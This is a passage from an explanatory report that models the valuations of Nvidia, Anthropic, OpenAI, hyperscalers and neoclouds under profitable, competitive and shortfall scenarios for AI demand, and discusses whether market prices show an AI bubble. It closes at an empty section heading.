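The stock would have to grow by 27% in the second year to keep orders at 70. If it grows by 10% every year instead, orders also recover by 10% a year and take five years to pass 70 again.

Chips that become obsolete quickly are bad for their owners but good for Nvidia, which sells the replacements. The same slowdown would reduce orders by only 22% if buyers replaced a third of their chips each year, but by half if they replaced a tenth. The actual rate may be closer to a tenth for the next few years, because companies bought most of their AI chips recently.

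Goldman Sachs's figures put total AI investment since 2022 at about $0.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026 (up 125%), and imply about $3.25 trillion by the end of 2027 (up 81%). If companies then halved their spending in 2028, the total would still grow by 22%, before subtracting retired equipment. Data centres could therefore serve many more customers that year even while chip makers went through a severe slump.

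### What Nvidia would be worth in each case

The valuation here is an illustration based on round assumptions, and not a forecast. It treats profit as free cash flow, which is reasonable for Nvidia because other companies own most of the factories that make its chips. If P₁ is profit in fiscal 2028, P₂ is profit in fiscal 2029 and profit grows at a steady rate g after that, the discounted cash flow formula shortens to

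V = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/((r − g)(1 + r))

In every case, Nvidia meets its fiscal 2028 target and keeps half of its revenue as profit. The cases first differ in fiscal 2029, when growth in the compute stock slows from the 50% in the earlier example.

| | Profitable | Competitive | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in fiscal 2028 | $720 billion | $720 billion | $720 billion |
| Growth of the compute stock in fiscal 2029 | 31% | 27% | None |
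| Sales in fiscal 2029 | $792 billion | $720 billion | $310 billion |
| Net margin from fiscal 2029 | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Yearly growth after fiscal 2029 | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Value of Nvidia | $6.3 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

In the competitive case, for example, profit in fiscal 2029 is 35% of $720 billion, or $252 billion. Dividing by 7% gives $3.6 trillion, or $3.27 trillion when discounted by one year. Profit of $360 billion in fiscal 2028, discounted the same way, adds $0.33 trillion.

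The lower net margins come from assuming that Nvidia's gross margin falls to about 50%, either because customers who make little profit bargain harder or because chips are in surplus. The net margin is lowest in the shortfall case because Nvidia spreads its research and other operating costs over fewer sales. The discount rate is the same in every case because the probabilities already account for the chance of a bad outcome, and a higher rate would count it twice.

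Even the shortfall value could be too high, because Nvidia might be left with parts it has promised to buy and cannot use. It took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 when American export rules reduced demand for one chip made for China. Writing off a quarter of today's supply commitments would cost almost $100 billion. An earlier slump would lower the company's value further, to about $1.2 trillion if sales fell to $310 billion in fiscal 2028 rather than a year later. Manufacturing Dive reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects demand to exceed supply at least until early 2028, but she was describing her own company's order book.

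To find which assumption matters most, one can start with the competitive case and change one number at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Value of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in fiscal 2029 | $310 billion to $792 billion | $1.7 trillion to $3.9 trillion |
| Net margin | 30% to 50% | $3.1 trillion to $5.0 trillion |
| Discount rate | 11% to 9% | $3.2 trillion to $4.2 trillion |
| Later growth | 2% to 4% | $3.2 trillion to $4.1 trillion |

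In this model, Nvidia's value depends most on sales after the slowdown, and almost as much on the margin. Each percentage point of growth in the world's stock of compute in fiscal 2029 adds about $70 billion to that value. The latest sales forecasts are close to the competitive case. SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to reach $923 billion in 2030. Three-quarters of that would be about $690 billion, slightly less than Nvidia's implied target for fiscal 2028.

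### What probabilities does the share price imply?

During trading on 4 December, Nvidia's shares cost $136.81 and the company was worth $3.30 trillion, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026). The shares then recovered a little, and the company was worth about $3.35 trillion at the close.

That is 9.3 times the $360 billion profit the illustration assumes for fiscal 2028. At a 10% discount rate, a profit that stayed the same forever would be worth ten times its annual amount. Investors who require a 10% return must therefore doubt Nvidia's target or expect its profit to fall later.

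With three outcomes, an investor has to assume the probability of one, such as the competitive case, before calculating the other two probabilities from the price.

| Chance of the competitive case | Implied chance of the profitable case | Implied chance of the shortfall case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 22% | 38% |
| 60% | 13% | 27% |

Today's price implies that a shortfall is more likely than the profitable case in all three rows, but this result depends on the discount rate. If investors require a 12% annual return for holding such a risky share, and the competitive case has a 40% chance, the same price implies a 43% chance of the profitable case and a 17% chance of a shortfall. Any claim that the market expects AI to fail therefore depends on an assumption about the return investors require for taking risk.

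### When cheap AI helps chip makers

Competition between AI developers can increase chip sales. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a batch of work that uses $2 of compute. A rival forces the price down to $5, and customers buy twice as much. The developer still collects $10 but now spends $4 on compute, so its profit before other costs falls from $8 to $6 and its compute suppliers' sales double.

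The result depends on why AI became cheaper. If prices fell because developers accepted lower profits, any increase in use requires more compute. If they fell because each answer needs only a third as much compute, customers have to request three times as many answers to keep chip demand level. Gundlach and colleagues found efficiency improving at about that rate each year, so chip makers need AI use to grow very quickly.

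Low profits could also reduce research budgets, and research uses most of Anthropic's compute. Nvidia does not report revenue from training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so outsiders cannot tell how much of its revenue depends on those budgets.

In the competitive case, the larger threat to Nvidia is that cloud companies might use their own chips. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that Nvidia sells for $100 costs it about $25 to make. Suppose a cloud company could get the same work from a chip of its own design for $60, including its partners' profits. If it now spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia's chips, it would save $4 billion a year, less the cost of the design team. While customers are waiting for compute, the company may be willing to pay Nvidia's price to open a data centre sooner. Once competition has reduced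 its own profits, it has more reason to switch to its own chips.

Nvidia's value in the competitive case depends heavily on in-house chips. Nvidia would be worth $5.0 trillion if cheap AI kept demand high and the company held its 50% net margin. It would be worth $2.5 trillion if the margin fell to 35% and rival chips also took a third of its fiscal 2029 sales. Its current market value lies between the two, so shareholders could gain or lose in the competitive case.

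Nvidia may already be getting a smaller share of hyperscalers' capital spending. Its sales to them grew by 71% in a year, while the combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta grew by about 86%. This is weak evidence, because the quarters compared end a month apart, Nvidia may count other companies as hyperscalers, and capex also includes buildings and warehouses.

Tunguz thinks Nvidia faces a dilemma over its customers. The hyperscalers can pay, but they are designing replacements for its chips. Neoclouds and AI developers, he says, build no competing chips (though Anthropic uses many of Google's), but many need Nvidia's financial help. Neoclouds and AI developers' share of Nvidia's data centre sales slipped from 45.3% to 44.1% in the latest quarter as Nvidia tightened its financing terms. Circular financing would also make a shortfall more expensive for Nvidia, which disclosed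 in August that it could owe up to $108.5 billion on guarantees, according to Fortune (2026).

### Did the shares fall because of demand?

Nvidia's November results beat expectations. Analysts had forecast revenue of $109 billion for the quarter and $125 billion for the next, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the shares rose more than 2% in late trading, then fell about 13% to $127.16.

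Doubts about demand could explain part of this fall, since the outlook implied slower weekly growth and a lower margin. But Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had also resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the chairman said he did not plan to bring Huang back. American regulators were also investigating the company's accounting.

The dates help to separate the two causes. AiSeek reports that the shares fell by 44% over seven weeks, removing $2.5 trillion of market value, which implies that Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion in early October. It was worth about $4.2 trillion on 11 November, the last close before the resignation, judging from the prices in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Narrow Loss to 4.12% in 11:08 a.m. ET Snapshot*. About $1.5 trillion of the loss therefore came before Huang left, and about $1.0 trillion after.

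Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks later. Its market value then rose by more than $950 billion in a day, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its figure deserves caution, but the gain is close to what the company had lost since his resignation. Chip orders had not risen by a similar amount, so the rebound suggests that most of the fall after his resignation reflected concern about Nvidia's management. The earlier fall is more likely to reflect doubts about AI or the wider market.

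This makes implied probabilities an unreliable measure of opinion about AI. With a 40% chance of the competitive case and a 10% discount rate, the value of $4.2 trillion on 11 November implied a 21% chance of a shortfall. At the low of about $3.2 trillion, the implied chance was about 42%, but few investors can have thought that one man's resignation made a shortfall twice as likely.

Nvidia's shares fell by 7.81% on 4 December, when two pieces of bad news arrived together. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia also delayed its formal quarterly report because of material weaknesses, or serious flaws in its internal checks. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*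 (2026) links these weaknesses to the events around Huang. The company is still investigating whether one of his relationships broke American laws or its own policies, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*.

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in AI chips, fell by more than 8% that day, Intel by more than 7% and Broadcom by more than 4%, according to 每日经济新闻. None of them had Nvidia's filing problem, so doubts about demand probably explain much of Nvidia's fall too. The weaknesses in Nvidia's controls do not show that its sales figures are wrong, but investors have more reason than usual to wait for the full report.

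### A chip manufacturer and a memory maker

Nvidia designs chips, companies such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them, and companies such as SK Hynix and Micron supply the memory. A fall in orders would affect their profits differently. Suppose one company of each kind has revenue of $100 million and then sells 36% fewer units. The designer has few fixed costs, but the other two must maintain expensive factories. The memory maker also has to cut its price by 30%, because its product is similar to its rivals'.

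| Imaginary company | Costs that vary with sales | Fixed costs | Profit before the fall | Profit after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | $25 million | $8 million | $67 million | $40 million |
| Chip manufacturer | $20 million | $35 million | $45 million | $16 million |
| Memory maker | $20 million | $35 million | $45 million | Loss of $3 million |

TSMC is better protected than Nvidia against in-house chips, because if Google replaces an Nvidia chip with its own, TSMC can make either one. TSMC would do well in a competitive case with high AI use, even if Nvidia lost a third of its sales. In the shortfall case, it would have built factories for orders it didn't receive.

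Memory makers gain the most from a shortage. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices would rise further next year. Higher memory prices are probably one reason Nvidia expects a lower gross margin. If so, some of its profit is moving to memory makers. Memory makers also benefit from in-house chips, which need fast memory too. But the high prices behind their profits could fall quickly if buyers wanted less compute just as new memory factories opened. An investor who values a memory maker on this year's profit is therefore assuming that the shortage will last.

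## What would AI developers and cloud companies be worth under each answer?

Investors paid $83 a share when Anthropic went public in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. To justify that price, Anthropic would need revenue of roughly $420 billion a year by 2031. A developer with large fixed bills for compute could be worth almost nothing if its revenue falls far short. Hyperscalers also have income from older businesses, but the shareholders of an indebted neocloud can lose everything if rents for computing power fall by an eighth.

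### What investors paid for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83 and sold more shares than planned, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Including the extra shares that its banks had an option to buy, Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic did this in a falling market, with the Nasdaq Composite losing 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*.

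Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, after touching $73.85 the week before (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). The latest price, from early December, is $119.68 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*), which values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion.

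Anthropic's share price rose 62% from its low in less than two weeks, in the middle of a quarter, with no new financial accounts to explain the rise. The company sold only about 6% of its shares to the public, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers sets the price for the whole company.

OpenAI's latest funding round, which it was still trying to complete on 2 December, values it at $1.25 trillion. It had raised $11 billion at that valuation by 7 November (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it now wants $20 billion, and some analysts think the valuation may have to fall again (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). OpenAI has also postponed its listing until the first half of 2027. At its recent operating loss of about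 $13.5 billion a quarter, $20 billion would last less than five months.

A private valuation is weaker evidence of a company's worth than a share price. A few investors negotiate it, sometimes with protections that ordinary shareholders don't get, and they can't easily sell at that price afterward.

### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

Nobody can forecast Anthropic's cash flow with much confidence, so it is easier to start from the price and ask what would justify it. If the company pays no dividends, the calculation is

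Required revenue in five years = V × (1 + r)⁵ / (multiple × net margin)

V is the price of the whole company today, and r is the yearly return its buyers want. The multiple is what investors will pay in five years for each dollar of yearly profit, and the net margin is the share of revenue kept as profit.

Investors who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation and want a 12% annual return need the company to be worth $2.64 trillion in 2031. If it is valued at 25 times profit then, it must earn $106 billion a year. At a 25% net margin, that requires $423 billion in annual revenue.

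That is nine times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and six times the third quarter's figure. Revenue would have to grow by 44% a year for five years from the third quarter's level to reach it. Anthropic has grown far faster, but from a much smaller base.

| Required revenue in 2031 | Net margin of 15% | Net margin of 25% | Net margin of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times profit | $1,175 billion | $705 billion | $504 billion |
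| 25 times profit | $705 billion | $423 billion | $302 billion |
| 35 times profit | $504 billion | $302 billion | $216 billion |

A multiple of 25 times profit is optimistic. If all profit is free cash flow, a buyer in 2031 who wants a 10% annual return should pay that much only if they expect profit to grow by almost 6% a year forever. Nvidia's price on 4 December was about nine times the profit it would make if it met its sales target for fiscal 2028. At ten times profit, Anthropic would need more than $1 trillion of revenue.

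The margin is uncertain too. Anthropic spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, a net margin of 25% would leave 18 cents for staff, sales, tax and everything else, so reaching 25% probably depends on compute taking a smaller share of revenue.

PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, made a similar estimate before Anthropic published its accounts. It concluded that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and a gross margin of 40% to 50%, to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May. For the same valuation, the formula above gives only about $240 billion of revenue in 2030, with a 25% net margin and a multiple of 25, so PitchBook's assumptions are much harsher. Scaling PitchBook's range up to a $1.5 trillion valuation gives required revenue of $540 billion to $700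 billion.

PitchBook also found that a gross margin below 35% would cut the company's value by 70% to 81%. A drop of about ten points has such a large effect because other costs don't shrink along with the gross margin. If those costs take 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, a 45% gross margin leaves 15 cents of profit and a 34% margin leaves 4 cents, which is 73% less.

New Constructs, a research firm, published the lowest estimate. It said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to Constantin. That is not much more than the $131 billion of cash that Anthropic held before the share sale. Under the formula, with the same margin and multiple, a $144 billion valuation would require revenue of only $41 billion in 2031, less than Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The estimate makes sense only if Anthropic earns very little profit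 on its sales or loses customers.

Dilution raises all these figures, because Anthropic pays its employees partly in new shares, which shrink everyone else's part of the company. If the number of shares grows by 3% a year, there will be 16% more of them in 2031. For each share to return 12% a year, the company would then have to be worth $3.07 trillion and take in $490 billion. (Shares sold for cash do less harm, because the company gets money for them. The new shares in November came to about 8% of the total and raised nearly $120 billion.)

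By the same method, OpenAI would need revenue of $352 billion, which is about seven times its annualised revenue at the end of November ($50 billion), to justify its $1.25 trillion valuation. Insiders blame its lack of growth this autumn on customers not increasing their spending, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company, however, points to its fast-growing advertising business. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027. If it began that year at an annual rate of $50 billion and grew by a constant percentage each month, it would have to end the year at an annual rate of about $190 billion to meet that forecast.

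Together the two developers would need about $775 billion in revenue in 2031, which is 43% to 65% of what Bain thinks existing AI products could bring in by then. Two companies could conceivably take that share, but they would have to keep it while Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers sell competing models. At Anthropic's price in early December, the two would need $960 billion.

### A developer in the three cases

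An imaginary developer has signed contracts for compute costing $180 billion a year. The table shows its position five years from now. The discount rate is 10%, as in the valuation of Nvidia. The figures leave out tax and any cash the developer makes or loses during those five years.

| | Profitable | Competitive | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $450 billion | $280 billion | $120 billion |
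| Compute under contract | $180 billion | $180 billion | $180 billion |
| Other costs | $135 billion | $70 billion | $45 billion |
| Profit | $135 billion | $30 billion | loss of $105 billion |
| Multiple of profit | 25 | 15 | none |
| Value today | $2.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion | nothing |

In the competitive case, customers use as much AI as in the profitable case, but rivals force the price down by 38%. The data centres are full, but the developer still loses 87% of its value because most of the lost revenue would have been profit.

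The fixed contracts add $0.9 trillion to the developer's value if AI succeeds, but leave it worth nothing if AI disappoints. Without them, the developer would buy compute only as it needed it. In the profitable case, high demand would push rents up by a third, and the developer would pay $240 billion for compute, make a profit of $75 billion and be worth $1.2 trillion. In the shortfall case, it would need only half as much compute, at rents a third lower, and would pay $60 billion, make a profit of $15 billion and be worth about $140 billion.

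A real developer's shares probably would not fall to zero immediately. After the share sale, Anthropic should have about $250 billion in cash, enough to cover a loss of $105 billion a year for more than two years, and it can end some of its contracts early. It could also renegotiate, since a supplier may accept lower rent to keep a customer from going bankrupt.

A buyer who accepts the table's values and pays $1.5 trillion must think the profitable case has a 67% to 72% chance, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two cases. At the early December price, the company costs slightly more than it would be worth even in the profitable case, so buyers must think a larger success is possible than that case assumes.

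In the earlier illustration, Nvidia's share price implied at most a 40% chance of the profitable case. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's price if both depend on the same outcome. Anthropic's buyers may expect it to take customers from OpenAI, which would not raise chip sales, or they may expect developers to need fewer chips for each dollar of revenue. The round numbers in either illustration could also be badly off. Nvidia's shares were falling in the same week that Anthropic's price reached its record, so the record does not show that investors were confident in the whole industry.

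### Why investors punished Alphabet for a good quarter

Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after it published its third-quarter results on 28 October, erasing $500 billion of market value. Subhani reports that Alphabet's revenue had grown by 25% and Google Cloud's had doubled. This growth suggests that customers were still interested in AI.

Investors objected that Alphabet's operations brought in about $42 billion, some $9 billion less than it spent on capex. Its market value fell 13%, or 55 times that shortfall, which means investors also expected less from later years. At a 10% discount rate, a 13% fall is what would happen if all of Alphabet's future cash arrived about 18 months late. It also equals the loss if about two and a half years of capex, at the 2026 rate, earned nothing. Revenue had also missed forecasts, so the spending was probably not the only reason for the fall.

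Unlike a developer, a hyperscaler can cut capex and still collect cash from its older businesses. If Alphabet had halved its capex that quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $17 billion instead of minus $9 billion, with no harm to that quarter's advertising sales. Alphabet could not make this cut overnight because it has already signed large purchase commitments, but its older businesses would keep producing cash in the meantime.

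The next table values an imaginary hyperscaler that has spent $400 billion on AI data centres and owns 15% of the developer described above.

| | Profitable | Competitive | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older businesses | $2.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| AI data centres | $0.8 trillion | $0.25 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 15% of the developer | $0.31 trillion | $0.04 trillion | nothing |
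| Total | $3.6 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The hyperscaler is worth 28% less in the shortfall case than in the profitable case, while the developer loses all its value. If the hyperscaler had also committed to buy $200 billion of equipment it could no longer use, and that equipment were worth a quarter of its price, the hyperscaler's value would fall by another $150 billion.

The older businesses would differ from case to case, although the table assumes they stay the same. People who ask a chatbot instead of searching the web see fewer of Google's advertisements, and that threat is greatest if AI succeeds. Search therefore partly insures Alphabet against a shortfall, because it would be safer in that case, though it may suffer in the profitable one. Meta is less protected in another way, because it has no large cloud business through which to rent out chips it doesn't need.

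### How stakes in developers tie the companies together

Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers of the $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares, and all three also sell to Anthropic. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, which are converting into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Such a stake partly protects a hyperscaler against losing customers to the developer it has invested in. If Claude beats Google's Gemini models, Alphabet loses some customers but gains on its Anthropic shares, and it still rents chips to Anthropic. If customers lose interest in AI itself, the stake exposes the hyperscaler to the double loss that the IMF warned about. In the table above, the 15% stake accounts for nearly a third of the difference between the best and worst cases, although it is less than a tenth of the company's value even in the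 best case.

Share prices already move together, but by different amounts. Moadel (2026) reports in *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* that early on 20 November, Anthropic was down 14%, the neocloud CoreWeave 6% and Amazon 2%. The companies that depend more on AI fell further, as one would expect. Technology shares fell generally that day, so the stakes themselves may explain little of the decline.

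The 4 December news about OpenAI's revenue is better evidence. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and that the data-centre operators CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN dropped sharply. None of the four had published bad results that day. Nvidia's late filing had also hurt AI shares, but it is hard to see why it would do so much damage to the companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

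Stakes in AI developers can also mislead anyone who values a hyperscaler at a multiple of its profit. When a developer's valuation rises, its investors may record the increase in their stakes' value as profit. A hyperscaler with a 15% stake in Anthropic would have gained about $80 billion as Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion in November. At 25 times profit, that gain would seem to add $2 trillion to the hyperscaler's value, more than all of Anthropic was worth. A careful investor subtracts such gains from profit before applying the multiple, then adds the market value of the stake once.

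### How a neocloud can lose all its equity

A neocloud has no older business, and lenders have paid for most of its chips. One might have chips and buildings that cost $1 billion, financed with $800 million of debt and $200 million of shareholders' equity. If it collects $440 million of rent a year and spends 40% of that, or $176 million, on electricity, staff and other running costs, it has $264 million a year left. Over five years, that income is worth $1 billion at a 10% discount rate, the same as the chips and buildings cost.

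| | At the start | Rents fall by 10% | Rents fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $440 million | $396 million | $352 million |
| Running costs | $176 million | $176 million | $176 million |
| Left over each year | $264 million | $220 million | $176 million |
| Value of chips and buildings | $1,000 million | $834 million | $667 million |
| Debt | $800 million | $800 million | $800 million |
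| Equity | $200 million | $34 million | minus $133 million |

A 12% fall in rent is enough to bring the equity to zero, because running costs and debt stay the same. A 20% fall in rent takes away a third of what is left each year after running costs. The whole loss then falls on the equity, which is a small share of the funding.

The company would also run out of cash. Repaying $800 million over five years at 8% interest takes about $200 million a year. The company could still make these payments if rents fell 10%, but if they fell 20% it would be $24 million short every year. The lenders would then take over equipment worth 83 cents for each dollar they are owed. A hyperscaler that had bought the same equipment without borrowing would lose a third of its investment but stay in business.

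The table assumes that everybody expected rents to stay level. A sensible lender allows for the usual decline as better chips arrive, so the danger is a larger fall than anybody planned for. Long contracts at a fixed rent also protect a neocloud from falling rents, but one with a single large tenant is safe only while that tenant can pay.

Neocloud shares can be worth a lot in the profitable case for the same reason. If rents rose by 20% and stayed there, the equity in the example would grow from $200 million to $534 million. Debt magnifies shareholders' gains and losses, much as a large mortgage does for a homeowner.

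### Who could gain if AI disappoints?

Buyers with cash could profit from other companies' failures. If the lenders in the example sold the neocloud's equipment for $500 million, and it kept earning $176 million a year after running costs for five years, the new owner would make about 22% a year, though the original shareholders would still have lost everything. Hyperscalers with little debt are the obvious buyers, but they would also have too many chips of their own. They would need to buy quickly, because chips lose their value much sooner than railways or cables.

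A developer with cash and few fixed contracts could rent compute cheaply and win customers from rivals that were cutting back. It might end the slump with a larger share of a smaller market. Anthropic's cash would help it do this, but its fixed contracts would make it harder.

Companies outside the AI business might gain more reliably. Makers of phones and ordinary computers now compete with data centres for memory, which would probably get cheaper if chip orders fell. Software and outsourcing companies whose shares have fallen because investors expect AI to replace them would look safer. Xinhua reported that health care shares and most others outside technology held up better than technology shares on 4 December. That fits the idea that some investors were moving their money to other industries rather than out of shares. But weak employment figures that day had also lowered expectations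 of interest rate rises, which helps most companies.

Even these gains depend on the slump staying inside the industry. A phone maker pays less for memory, but it sells fewer phones if falling share prices make its customers feel poorer.

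## Do market prices show that AI shares are in a bubble?

Market prices cannot show whether AI shares are in a bubble, because every test depends on an assumption about what the shares are really worth. AI shares looked expensive in July 2026 under Goldman Sachs's main assumptions. Much of the drop that autumn had to do with borrowing costs and politics rather than how useful AI is.

### Why a bubble is hard to test for

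A share is in a bubble when it costs more than the discounted value of the cash its owner can expect. Wang and Chen write this as

P = F + B

where P is the price, F is the value of the expected cash and B is the bubble. Investors may knowingly pay for B if they expect to sell the share for more. But B produces no cash, so it has to grow at the return they require. If they require 10%, and the bubble has a one-in-five chance of bursting each year, it must grow by 37.5% in every year it survives (0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1).

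Nobody can observe a share's fundamental value, F. Suppose a share costs $100 and should pay $5 next year and 4% more each year after that. If investors require a return of 9% a year (the discount rate), the share is worth 5/(0.09 − 0.04) = $100, and there is no bubble. If they require 10%, it is worth $83, and $17 of the price is a bubble. If they require 8%, it is worth $125 and is a bargain. An analyst who finds a bubble may therefore just have chosen the wrong discount rate. The economist Eugene Fama, a sceptic about bubbles, argues that any test for a bubble is a joint test of the market and the analyst's own model.

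Some statistical tests avoid estimating F and check only whether the price has grown explosively. Wang and Chen point out that explosive growth doesn't prove investors are irrational. Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in a year, so its value could have risen explosively even if investors had priced it perfectly. In May, they concluded that some parts of the industry, including private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects, showed signs of a bubble. They thought the valuations of the largest chip and cloud companies had much better support from current revenue and high margins.

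A claim that shares are in a bubble is also difficult to disprove. econjared's *updating our ai bubble call* is a follow-up to an October 2025 New York Times article, which argued that a bubble was more likely than not. AI shares then rose by roughly another 25%, and the follow-up still calls them "bubbly". We would expect a further rise if the claim was wrong, but also if a bubble was still growing.

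### The boom that companies must be expecting

Another approach is to ignore share prices and work out what companies must believe about AI from how much they invest in it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts with 2022, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capex. If that spending only replaced worn-out equipment, and equipment lasts four years, the companies owned $620 billion worth of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027.

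In the model, a company that becomes X times as productive wants X times as much equipment. For simplicity, the companies buy all of it in the first year, when a quarter of their old equipment also wears out. They then replace a quarter of the new, larger stock in each of the next three years. In billions of dollars, their total spending is

620 × (X − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × X = 2,452

which gives X = 2.69. The spending makes sense, in other words, only if the companies expect their AI businesses to become about 2.7 times as productive. Those businesses made up about 3% of the American economy before the boom, so the gain would add about 5% to GDP by 2030.

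Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Further booms | Assumed chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% follows from the investment figures. The 58% needs two more booms, and Wachter and Wachter chose odds of 50% because they express the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the 5% is ambitious. It works out at 0.8 percentage points a year over seven years, while Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, thinks AI could add about half a point a year over the next decade. (Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, calls this the technology's real promise.)

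This method can't rule out a bubble, because it assumes that the companies are not wasting their money. Wachter and Wachter say that investment reveals what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. If they are, the result will be what Wachter and Wachter call "the largest misallocation of capital in history". The data centres will lose money, share prices will fall, and some borrowers will miss interest payments or go bankrupt. Companies would then invest less, reducing expected GDP growth.

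Managers could also be right about AI but overestimate how much of the market their own companies will win. If all five expect to win most of the same market, their combined spending overstates what AI can earn. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. Amazon's spending implies that its AI business will become 2.0 times as productive, Alphabet's implies 3.1 times and Oracle's 6.1 times. These increases are still large, but Oracle could also justify its spending by taking customers from the other four, without AI becoming any more productive.

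The calculation also assumes that investors require the same return as before the boom. In this model, a fall in that return from 15% to 10% would by itself make companies want 22% more equipment, and the implied productivity gain would drop from 2.7 times to 2.2 times. High share prices help companies raise money cheaply, so some of the investment that seems to justify those prices may be a result of them.

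### Can an overvaluation pay for itself?

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) argues that prices can be too high and still do lasting good. In his model, the economy can settle into one of two states, with either little AI capital or a lot. The high-capital state can last because AI does work that companies used to pay people for, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As the owners get richer, they save a larger share of their income, and the extra savings lower the return that capital has to earn.

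Investors who valued everything correctly would never move the economy from the first state to the second, but overconfident investors might. If they overestimate what AI capital earns, they bid its price above the cost of building it, so companies build more. The boom succeeds if the build-up passes a certain threshold before investors discover their mistake, because beyond that point even well-informed investors would keep it going. If they discover the mistake sooner, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to the first state.

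The outcome therefore depends on how fast investors learn. Caballero has their excess optimism shrink over time according to

x = x₀ / (1 + ht)

where x₀ is the optimism at the start, t is the number of years and h is the speed of learning. Say investors begin by expecting 6 percentage points a year too much, and the boom continues as long as they expect at least 2 points too much. If h is 0.25, it can last eight years. If h is 1, it lasts only two, so a build-up that needs five years fails. (In the full model, the optimism needed shrinks as companies install more capital.)

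Caballero has changed his account of interest rates. The original January version relied on a feedback that lowered the return investors required, and a loss of confidence could cause the crash they feared. In the July revision, demand for funds raises interest rates during the boom, and rates fall below their old level only if the economy reaches the high-capital state. The revision fits 2026 better because government bond yields have been rising, though Vamvakidis and Wu attribute the rise to energy prices, government debt and growth in general.

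Even a successful boom doesn't justify the highest prices. In Caballero's model, the price of capital eventually returns to the level at which companies replace only what wears out. In it, investors who bought at the top lose money, while workers end up with higher wages. So a fall in AI shares would not show that the boom had failed.

The model describes a possibility, and Caballero does not estimate how likely it is. The high-capital state can exist only if AI capital saves more in wages than it costs to replace as it wears out. This is hard to achieve with chips that last five years.

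### Booms and crashes without irrational investors

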